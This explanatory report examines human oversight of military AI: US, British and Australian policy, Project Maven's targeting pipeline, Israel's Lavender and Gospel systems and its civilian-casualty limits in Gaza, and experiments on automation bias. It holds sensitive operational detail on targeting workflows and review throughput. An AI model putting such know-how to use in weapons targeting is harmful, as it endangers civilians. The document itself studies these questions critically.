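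In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the two reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The directive sets no test of urgency and no time limit for a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones, and urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and make the reviews transparent. The procedure is difficult to evaluate without that transparency. Just Security reads the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and knows of no reports to the contrary, but the Pentagon has not directly said so.

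### Pressure to change the rules in 2026

The 2023 text remained in force into the summer of 2026. On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", but it also calls for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. The update was still pending in late July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

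On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgement and responsibility in the use of autonomous weapons and military AI. It also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents to Congress, but it doesn't define human judgement. Putting the rules into law would still make a difference, because the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive without asking Congress.

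Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made it more awkward to refuse requests to use weapons that shoot down drones. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, he told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, adds that completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

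This makes some sense, because unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over US bases and the harm caused by waiting usually goes unrecorded. But approving becomes easier than refusing if officials must record the risk of refusing without recording the risk of approving in the same way. A fairer rule would require them to record both risks.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's main directive on military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, including software that isn't part of a weapon, whereas Directive 3000.09 focuses on weapons. JSP 936 also has the main defence organisations appoint senior officers who are responsible for their organisation's use of AI. It requires "appropriate human oversight", which is no more exact than the American wording but applies to more of the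 software that influences a strike.

Australia published its policy in March 2026. It requires any use of AI to be lawful, follow a set of values-based principles and have controls in proportion to the risk, according to a 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion. The policy also commits the armed forces to legal reviews of new weapons. The article calls it "the right policy" but repeats a criticism from The Conversation, a news and analysis site, that it gives little detail on implementation. Australia's published doctrine on targeting and the law of war doesn't yet explain what the principles require of an officer approving a strike.

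The article describes a hypothetical case in which such an officer is on duty at 2:47 a.m. Software supplied by an ally recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94, based on intelligence from a team the officer has never met. The officer has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, including 30 for the legal adviser. The officer first asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own.

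This is one serving professional's scenario, and real decisions may allow more time. But like the Dutch red card holder before Hawija, the Australian officer has a veto and can see little of the intelligence. A policy that calls for proportionate controls doesn't specify which one the officer should apply before the 90 seconds run out. The article suggests some procedures that units could try in the meantime, and others have proposed broader changes to the approval chain.

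### Software that only recommends

The US directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". If a semi-autonomous weapon contains software that finds possible targets and points them out to an operator, that software has to meet the directive's rules on testing and clear controls, though it doesn't need senior review. But similar software that runs on a computer at headquarters and sends its suggestions to a targeting staff appears to fall outside the directive.

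The headquarters version may well influence more strikes. An error in software that ranks targets for a whole command can affect every list that reaches the commander, not just the attacks of one drone. Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) divide the work of such software into describing a situation, predicting what might happen and recommending an action. All three can shape a decision long before anyone chooses a weapon. Yet the main international talks, held in Geneva under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, are about autonomous weapons. An article in Just Security describes the same problem with the Pentagon's definitions, which become harder to apply as AI takes over work before and after a weapon is fired.

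The White House requires testing of AI throughout the national security agencies, including decision-support software. But its June memorandum also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum, whose accompanying framework had listed "high-impact" uses of AI that needed extra safeguards. A replacement policy for governing AI in national security systems was due within the same 90 days. Until such rules specify an official who must approve decision-support software before a command relies on it, the software has no clear equivalent of the approval required for an autonomous drone.

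Many military lawyers would reply that the existing rules are enough. Cherry and Johnson argue in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the law of war, US weapons reviews and the ordinary targeting process provide sufficient control even over lethal autonomous weapons. They wrote about weapons, not decision support, but their argument should apply more strongly to software that can't fire anything. A commander who accepts the software's advice has the same legal duties as if it had come from a human analyst, and new analysts don't each go through a senior review.

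Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, makes a similar case from experience. In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, he says that lawyers examine every weapon system throughout its life and that AI gets no exemption. People remain accountable for unlawful attacks whatever tools they used. Blanchard and Bruun also see three defensible options for decision support: having no special policy, adding it to the talks on autonomous weapons, or starting a separate process. They think the choice will ultimately depend on political appetite.

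The comparison with a human analyst is weaker than it looks, because a commander can ask an analyst how they know something and learn over months whom to trust. Software can repeat the same mistake across hundreds of targets, and each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. A legal adviser reviewing one strike would struggle to notice that a program regularly mistakes schools for barracks. Someone has to test the program on many cases before the force uses it, as part of approving the system rather than each strike.

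Legal review of new weapons might do that job. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Software that recommends targets isn't obviously a weapon, but it is arguably a means or method of warfare. Even if Article 36 covers it, a review at purchase may soon be out of date, because suppliers retrain and replace their models. According to The Cove, legal scholars have not settled whether each such change calls for a new review. It gives the example of the US government's break with the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, which suddenly made a change of supplier, and so of model, a practical concern. There is a precedent in Directive 3000.09, which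 already requires a new review when an autonomous weapon's algorithms change substantially.

Shanahan doesn't think the existing rules cover everything. In 2024, he could find no formal system for managing the risks of military AI in any country, so he proposed one with five tiers. Two of the tiers are for decision support. Software that plans attacks would count as critical and need thorough testing, while payroll or personnel software would not. He would still accept more risk in the critical tier than in weapons, presumably because a person reviews the software's recommendation before any attack. The extra risk this justifies depends on how often that person catches the software's mistakes, which a force could measure before approving the system.

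## AI recommendations reach the approvers: Maven and Gaza, 2017 to 2025

How often a reviewer catches a program's mistakes depends partly on how many recommendations arrive per hour. The US Project Maven began as software for labelling drone video and grew into a system that can handle a target from detection to approval. In Gaza, Israeli officers used software to find targets much faster than before, and at the same time their military allowed them to risk far more civilian lives in each strike.

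### From drone video to targeting

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than anyone could watch. By 2019, its drones in the Middle East alone had collected more than 4 million hours of video, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until late 2021, won support for it with a $120,000 demonstration. For the demonstration, a start-up trained a model on unclassified drone footage to put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared.

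*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that special operations troops in Somalia received the first algorithms by the end of 2017, found them useless and disconnected them. A contractor later helped them get some value from the software. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

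Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a much better figure from the early trials, about 80% accuracy after a week in combat conditions. Both figures could be right, because "accuracy" can mean several things. Suppose a video contains 100 trucks. If the software finds 80 of them but also labels 100 rocks and sheds as trucks, it has found 80% of the trucks, but 56% of its detections are wrong.

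Results also varied with the landscape. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The Afghan figure presumably predates the US withdrawal in 2021. In Ukraine the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, and the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use there. In May 2024 Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, claimed that its models matched or beat people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. He was not a neutral judge, since his agency produced the models, but the early figures are still a poor guide to the later software.

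These numbers measure only object recognition, which is one part of identifying a target. Even a perfect truck detector would not show whether a truck carries rockets or flour. One member of the Maven team argued that the ten Afghans killed by the 2021 Kabul drone strike would have lived if the drones' cameras had been equipped with AI sooner. Better detection might have drawn attention to the child in the video, but it would not have corrected the strike cell's misreading of an aid worker's errands.

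Google, an early partner, let its Maven contract lapse in 2019 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir built the main interface, which became the Maven Smart System. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used Maven to pass the Ukrainians the locations of possible targets, about 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. US forces relied on Maven for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven helped find the targets but did not decide on the strikes, and that people double-checked its output.

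### From detection to strike on one screen

Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, as the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, recalled in 2026. Cukor has said that people spent 97% of their time collecting the data and 3% analysing it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* uses public demonstrations and Palantir's documents to describe how the newer system works. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) studies the version that the 18th Airborne Corps developed through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Both sources, along with Nadibaidze and colleagues, describe a fairly clear division of labour.

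| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Combines satellite, drone, radar and other data on one map | Select the algorithms to run on the data |
| Detect | Draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue ones around no-strike zones | Review the labels and correct or confirm them |
| Nominate | Carries the target from the analyst to the decision-maker | Decide whether it is a valid, lawful target and how urgent it is |
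| Match to a weapon | Ranks available aircraft or other weapons by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel | Choose one |
| Approve | Sends the request through the chain of command | Approve or refuse it |
| Strike and assess | Connects the firing unit, displays the result and stores the damage assessment | Carry out the attack and judge its effect |

This arrangement can leave the tiers of approval unchanged. The software mostly shortens the work before and between the decisions. C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, reported in 2024 that passing a target digitally took less than a minute. Probasco describes the manual process as slow and prone to error, and having fewer people copy coordinates should reduce mistakes. But the people who copied them may also have noticed when something looked wrong, and a mistaken label can now reach the approver with a weapon already matched to it.

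The system can also restrict what each user sees by role and clearance. This makes it easier to share one map with allies, and NATO members joined a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. But an ally with a veto could, like the Dutch red card holder before Hawija, see the same screen as the Americans without seeing the intelligence behind it.

In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. Language models let analysts query the data in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and ask for possible courses of action. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. Processing a target does not mean striking it. She also warned that people are losing the ability to cross-check the work behind each decision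 because it now moves so fast.

CSIS is more optimistic and argues that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. It could if a command used the saved time for checking, but a command could equally use it for more targets. One officer described to Manson what agreeing with the algorithm was like: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed with her that Maven was a weapons system. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons leave out software that only recommends, on the assumption that it is not a weapons system.

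### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most quoted claim about Maven is that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched one that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The older cell is reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. The claim comes from Probasco, whose team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise.

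However, the 20 people achieved this in exercises, from simulations to live fire at practice targets, where nobody was hiding among civilians or trying to deceive them. Probasco did not set out to publish operational details and gives no rate of mistaken targets for either cell. It is also unclear whether the 2,000 people in 2003 did only the jobs that the 20 did later. The result is good evidence that software can replace much clerical work, but weak evidence about how well 20 people would judge real targets.

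The figure of 1,000 decisions an hour also comes from this study. Army leaders hoped to reach this rate, which included decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one.

### How long a reviewer has

The time available for checking follows from simple arithmetic:

minutes per target = 60 × reviewers ÷ targets per hour

At the start of the war with Iran in 2026, the US struck about 1,000 targets a day, or 42 an hour. Five people reviewing targets at that pace would have 300 working minutes between them each hour, or about seven minutes per target. A 30-minute review of each target would take 21 people working without pause, or 63 to cover a full day in eight-hour shifts. On the corps's busiest day for Ukraine, when it passed on 267 targets, five people would have had 27 minutes for each. At 1,000 decisions an hour, a cell of 20 doing nothing else would have 72 seconds per decision.

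These are averages under generous assumptions. If an intelligence analyst and a lawyer must both examine every target, the time each can spend falls by half. Rejected targets also take time, so a staff that rejects half the targets it reviews must review 84 to approve 42. But staff may have studied many of the targets for months before a war, so the rate of strikes can overstate how much checking remains on the day.

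Time is most limited for a senior approver, because there is usually only one. A general who had to approve all 42 targets would have less than a minute and a half for each. If only one target in ten exceeded the threshold for escalation, the general would have about 14 minutes for each. Raising the threshold therefore gives senior approvers more time per target, but leaves more of the dangerous strikes to junior officers. In October 2023 the Israeli military raised its threshold and increased the number of targets at the same time.

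### What Gospel and Lavender produced

On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led gunmen attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking around 250 hostages. Israel responded with an air campaign that had hit more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. The Israeli military said that it used AI to select many of those targets and that a system called Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

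Gospel produces lists of buildings and other structures. Human Rights Watch (2024), relying mainly on press reports, says the lists included tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets" (civilian buildings that the military attacked to create shock and turn the population against Hamas). Outsiders know little about how the software chose what to list.

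Much more is publicly known about Lavender, which dealt with people. *‘Lavender’*, Abraham's April 2024 investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine, cites six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people, most of them junior, as possible targets. This was not a count of people attacked, and it changed with the cut-off score officers chose. One officer said they lowered the cut-off on days when they were short of targets.

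Human Rights Watch thinks the underlying method was positive-unlabelled learning. Developers start with a list of people they believe to be militants, and the software looks for characteristics those people share. It then looks for the same characteristics in everyone else, whose status is unconfirmed. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, suggested in a 2021 book some characteristics that such a machine could use, such as changing phones every few months, moving house often or belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant. The weakness is that people who flee bombing also change their phones and addresses.

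The choice of training examples matters just as much. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Software trained on them would tend to pick out more people with civilian jobs. Other officers said Lavender sometimes marked police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people with the same name as a militant.

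The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of confirmed militants eligible for attack. The military also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

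That last denial is hard to reconcile with a talk that the head of data science at Unit 8200 gave in February 2023. He described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021, and said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. But *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, cites 16 soldiers and officials who described databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of them code-named Lavender. This is closer to the military's description. Officers may have used the name for the list, the scoring tool or both, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders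 can't settle such questions unless the military opens up its systems.

### A 90% sample and a 20-second check

According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked about two weeks into the war. They judged that Lavender had correctly identified a Hamas affiliation in 90% of cases. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists for junior militants, without having to examine the intelligence behind each name.

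A sample of that size is large enough to be useful, since with 400 names chance alone would shift the result by only about three percentage points either way. But the result holds only for the cut-off in use when the staff drew the sample, and a lower cut-off would normally let in more mistakes. Also, a person affiliated with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government, was not necessarily a member of its military wing. If 10% of the whole list had been errors, that would have been 3,700 people. The true number could be higher or lower, and no public record shows how many of them the military attacked.

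One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to the voice, because Hamas's military wing has no women. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check could detect that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother, which B. said happened often and caused most of the errors.

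The military says its directives required much more, obliging analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition and the military's own restrictions. It told the New York Times that officers always verified the automated systems' output, and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

Kingsley's reporting, which cites at least eight officers, suggests that the amount of checking varied between units. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. In others, three officers said, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military's written rules could therefore have existed alongside B.'s 20-second checks.

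The military could have reviewed all 37,000 names properly, though this would have slowed the campaign, and finding each man afterwards would have taken more time. Checking the list takes one person about 206 hours at 20 seconds a name and 18,500 hours at 30 minutes a name. A team of 100 analysts working eight hours a day could complete the longer review in a little over three weeks, and the military had hundreds of intelligence officers looking for targets. Abraham's sources describe a choice not to review the names this thoroughly. One of them defended it, arguing that in war an officer's time was worth spending on senior commanders and that for junior militants one had to accept the errors.

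### Israel's new limits on civilian deaths

The Israeli military sorts strikes into four risk levels. Level Zero allows no risk to civilians, Level One up to five civilian deaths, Level Two up to ten and Level Three up to 20. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit rarely reached ten. Kingsley reports that Level Three became the standard within hours of the Hamas attack, and uses military orders and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials to trace later changes.

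| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2023, 1 pm | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters |
| 8 October | Strikes in Gaza may endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total |
| 10 October | The military removes the daily limit |
| 5 November | Officers need special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |
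| Late January 2024 | Officers need special permission for nearly all strikes above that level, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders |

Mid-ranking officers had never had so much authority to attack so many kinds of target. They needed a senior commander's permission only to strike near a sensitive site, such as a school or clinic, and they regularly got it. Senior generals, or sometimes political leaders, decided on strikes expected to endanger more than 100 civilians, and they approved a few against Hamas leaders.

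Abraham's sources likewise describe limits that rose with the target's rank. Two of them said the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 civilian deaths, and that the army several times accepted more than 100 to kill a battalion or brigade commander. One source said the figure was about 300 for Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander killed on 17 October. B. recalled that the limit for junior militants fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again, which doesn't match the orders reported in the New York Times. He may have been describing his own unit's instructions. For comparison, a US general in the campaign against Islamic State said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command, and that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero.

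Authority also moved down the ranks in less formal ways. Officers used tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, to learn when a marked man entered his family home. One source told Abraham that, because the number of attacks had dropped, he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, without needing approval from anyone senior.

The military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement changed after 7 October, and said that the war was unlike any other because of the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. It told The Guardian that its legal policy on who counts as a lawful target had not changed, and that officers assessed the military advantage and expected harm of each strike individually, never by category, and did not attack if the harm would be excessive.

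These statements are compatible with numerical limits if officers treated 20 as a ceiling and still weighed each case beneath it. Abraham's sources say officers did not, and applied the permitted number to every suspected junior militant regardless of his importance. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support software can encourage this by turning a judgement about excessive harm into a calculation. In this case officers had already done so by issuing the limit of 20 on the first day, before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, although a fixed limit does suit software that delivers thousands of names.

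### Counting the people in a building

Applying a limit of 20 also requires knowing how many civilians are present. Earlier campaigns had often relied on extensive surveillance of the building. In the most careful cases during this war, officers hacked a target's phone to hear who was nearby, or tried to trace the phones of the building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. More often they used a simple model, according to 17 soldiers and officials who spoke to The New York Times.

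The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate the share of residents who remained in each. Officers then assumed that the same share remained in every building in the sector. If 16 people had lived in a house before the war and a quarter of the sector's residents were still there, the estimate for the house would be four.

Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. By 16 November 2023 most of the neighbourhood had left, but dozens of relatives had moved in with them. An Israeli strike that day killed at least 42 of the 52 people inside, according to two brothers who survived. The military said it was attacking a tunnel. The model's estimate for the house would have been only a handful of people. Phone service across Gaza had failed several hours earlier, so even a search for individual phones might have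 found nobody.

US special operations officers began warning their Israeli counterparts about the model that month. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance, but this had little effect for at least several weeks. The military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike, so officers had almost no way to find out how wrong the estimates were. A strike estimated to kill four people did not need a senior officer's approval, even if 50 people were actually in the house.

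### Faulty recommendations, hurried review or higher limits

People who blame AI for the deaths in Gaza often treat three explanations as one, though the evidence for each is different. The software may have recommended the wrong people, reviewers may have checked too little, or the military may have accepted too many civilian deaths even when it had the right target.

Faulty recommendations explain why the military attacked some people who weren't militants. The 10% error rate, the loose training data and the reused phones are all part of the explanation, and six officers told the New York Times that the databases were sometimes out of date. But these errors account for only part of the harm. Suppose the military bombs 100 homes, each containing one man from the list and ten civilians, and kills everyone. If ten of the listed men are civilians, 1,010 civilians die. With a perfect list, the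 military would have bombed only 90 homes, but 900 civilians would still have died. The household of 11 comes from an example one of Abraham's officers gave, and actual strikes varied a great deal.

The evidence of hurried review is strong, though much of it comes from anonymous officers. Eleven officers and officials told the New York Times that the air force used up much of its pre-war list of carefully researched targets within days. Five said that commanders encouraged many officers to propose a set number of new targets each day. Delays between checking a target and striking it also did harm. In mid-November the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after anyone had last confirmed where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. A longer review of the original file would not have prevented this, but a new check just before the attack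 might have.

The strike on Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, is the clearest case of the effect of higher limits on acceptable deaths. When Israel attacked his home in 2014, it first telephoned the neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023 it bombed the house where he was visiting his siblings, without warning, and killed him and 20 of his relatives. By then the rules allowed more deaths, and warnings had become optional three days earlier. A mistaken recommendation or a rushed identification doesn't explain the difference, because Israeli intelligence had known who he was for years. This strike and the one on Nofal also came before the date Abraham's sources give for the general approval of Lavender's lists.

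The wider figures support the same conclusion but don't show how much each cause contributed. The monitoring group Airwars recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had documented. That month, the military was operating under the new limits, using large bombs heavily and starting to use Lavender more widely. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* derived that percentage from a military intelligence database, obtained in May 2025, that listed about 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead. The percentage covers the whole war, so it reveals little about any one system or rule.

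Israel's explanation is that Hamas puts its fighters, weapons and tunnels among civilians. Abraham's sources partly agreed, and the explanation clearly matters for a strike on a tunnel under a house. It is less convincing for junior militants whom the military chose to bomb at home with their families. The sources said no military activity was taking place in those homes and the men were easier to find there.

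The evidence suggests that higher limits contributed most to the deaths per strike, at least in the first weeks. AI's main effect was probably on the number of strikes. The limit of 20 would have applied to far fewer attacks if analysts had still needed to build a case against each junior militant by hand, as they had for a few dozen senior commanders in earlier wars. It is uncertain how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One officer Abraham interviewed said it stopped after a week or two to save munitions, while another said the target list expanded to everyone Lavender had marked only when ground troops entered Gaza, a few weeks into the war.

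Comparing units could show how much the hurried checks added. Some units listened for proof that a man belonged to Hamas's military wing, while others accepted his name on a list as enough. They often used similar data in the same weeks. The military should have records of whom each unit chose to attack. At the end of 2024, it said that a panel appointed by the chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes.

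## What experiments show about people who approve machine advice, 2004 to 2026

Outsiders rarely learn which recommendations in a real campaign were wrong, so they can't work out how many of the wrong ones the approvers caught. Experimenters can work this out because they plant the errors themselves. Their experiments lose some realism because no lives are at stake and most volunteers are students or people recruited online. The experiments measure automation bias, which leads people to accept wrong advice, and sometimes also algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

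### Advice under time pressure

In 2004, the year after the Patriot shootdowns, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, warned about automation bias in time-critical decisions. She argued that highly automated decision aids suit rigid, predictable tasks better than military command, where conditions keep changing and no aid can be perfectly reliable. She and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later tested how people use such an aid to plan missile strikes when time runs short.

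Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, analysed the results of 16 people, mostly MIT students, who matched Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions. The participants could call up an automatic plan that obeyed the firm rules but usually wasn't the best possible. Each person did a calm five-minute version and a hurried one, in which new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes and left 90 seconds to plan again. Hurrying doubled the odds that they would use the automation. Their overall scores didn't fall significantly, possibly because the automation made up for the lost time.

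Relying on the planner was often sensible. The hurried participant with the best score accepted the automatic plan and then changed the assignment of one pair of missiles. Some others refused to use the planner because they thought they could do better by hand, and the experimenters had the impression that the new orders hurt these people's performance most. But since the automatic plans never broke a firm rule, the experiment can't show whether hurried people accept a machine's serious mistakes.

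In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), 159 online participants used a list of rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants worked four five-minute shifts, two of them with a 60-second countdown for each patient. The researchers expected the countdown to make people accept more bad advice when the advice appeared together with the question, but they found no significant increase. However, people who had already worked a timed shift kept hurrying after the countdown was removed, so the untimed shifts were a poor comparison.

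*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a clearer effect in pathology. Participants gave the AI's recommendation more weight under time pressure, and when the recommendation was wrong, their performance fell by more than time pressure alone would explain. Overall, though, time pressure hurt their performance less with the AI's help than without it. A rushed approver may therefore make better decisions on average with the software than without it, yet catch fewer of its mistakes than an unhurried one. That suits a job where the goal is to get the most answers right, but an approval gate exists to catch wrong recommendations.

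### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with no time limit, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds for each. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm", whether they described that adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

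People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. They did so more often after advice from a human than from an AI when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often after advice from an AI when it was described as still in testing. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was about 20% for participants with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

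These percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a high rate isn't necessarily evidence of bias. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but the researchers varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so time pressure may not be the reason. Participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, hardly better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

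### Random advice about whom to kill

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers told participants to imagine controlling an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey pictures of places for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to identify the missing symbol from memory. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

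The robot's opinion was random. It disagreed with the participant half the time, whoever was right.

| | Experiment 1 (135 people, laboratory) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold back when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

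The robot had introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the final decision was theirs. People changed their identification 68% of the time for a humanlike robot on a screen and 65% of the time for a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box, so targeting software doesn't need a face or a voice to have this effect.

Participants who gave in to the robot had some reason to take a second opinion, since they had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100 beforehand, against about 66 for those who held out. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was good at the task. In the second experiment they rated it as better than themselves, and they could not learn otherwise because they never found out which answers were right. People who approve machine advice in real decisions may also lack this feedback. Israeli officers in Gaza, for example, rarely learned how many civilians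 a strike had killed.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to how armed forces identify targets, and they recommend repeating the work with soldiers and police. The robot's advice was also unusually hard to check, because the evidence had disappeared before the robot gave its opinion. An analyst who can replay the drone video is much better placed to check a machine's advice than the participants were, though a general who sees only a summary of the video may not be.

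### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. The cadets came from a compulsory international relations course, and 45% of those invited completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

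The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. Both figures include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it.

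The cadets also responded more to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public's rates were almost the same for both descriptions, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets were generally more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits and also more worried about its dangers. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, meaning that their trust more closely matched the system's reliability.

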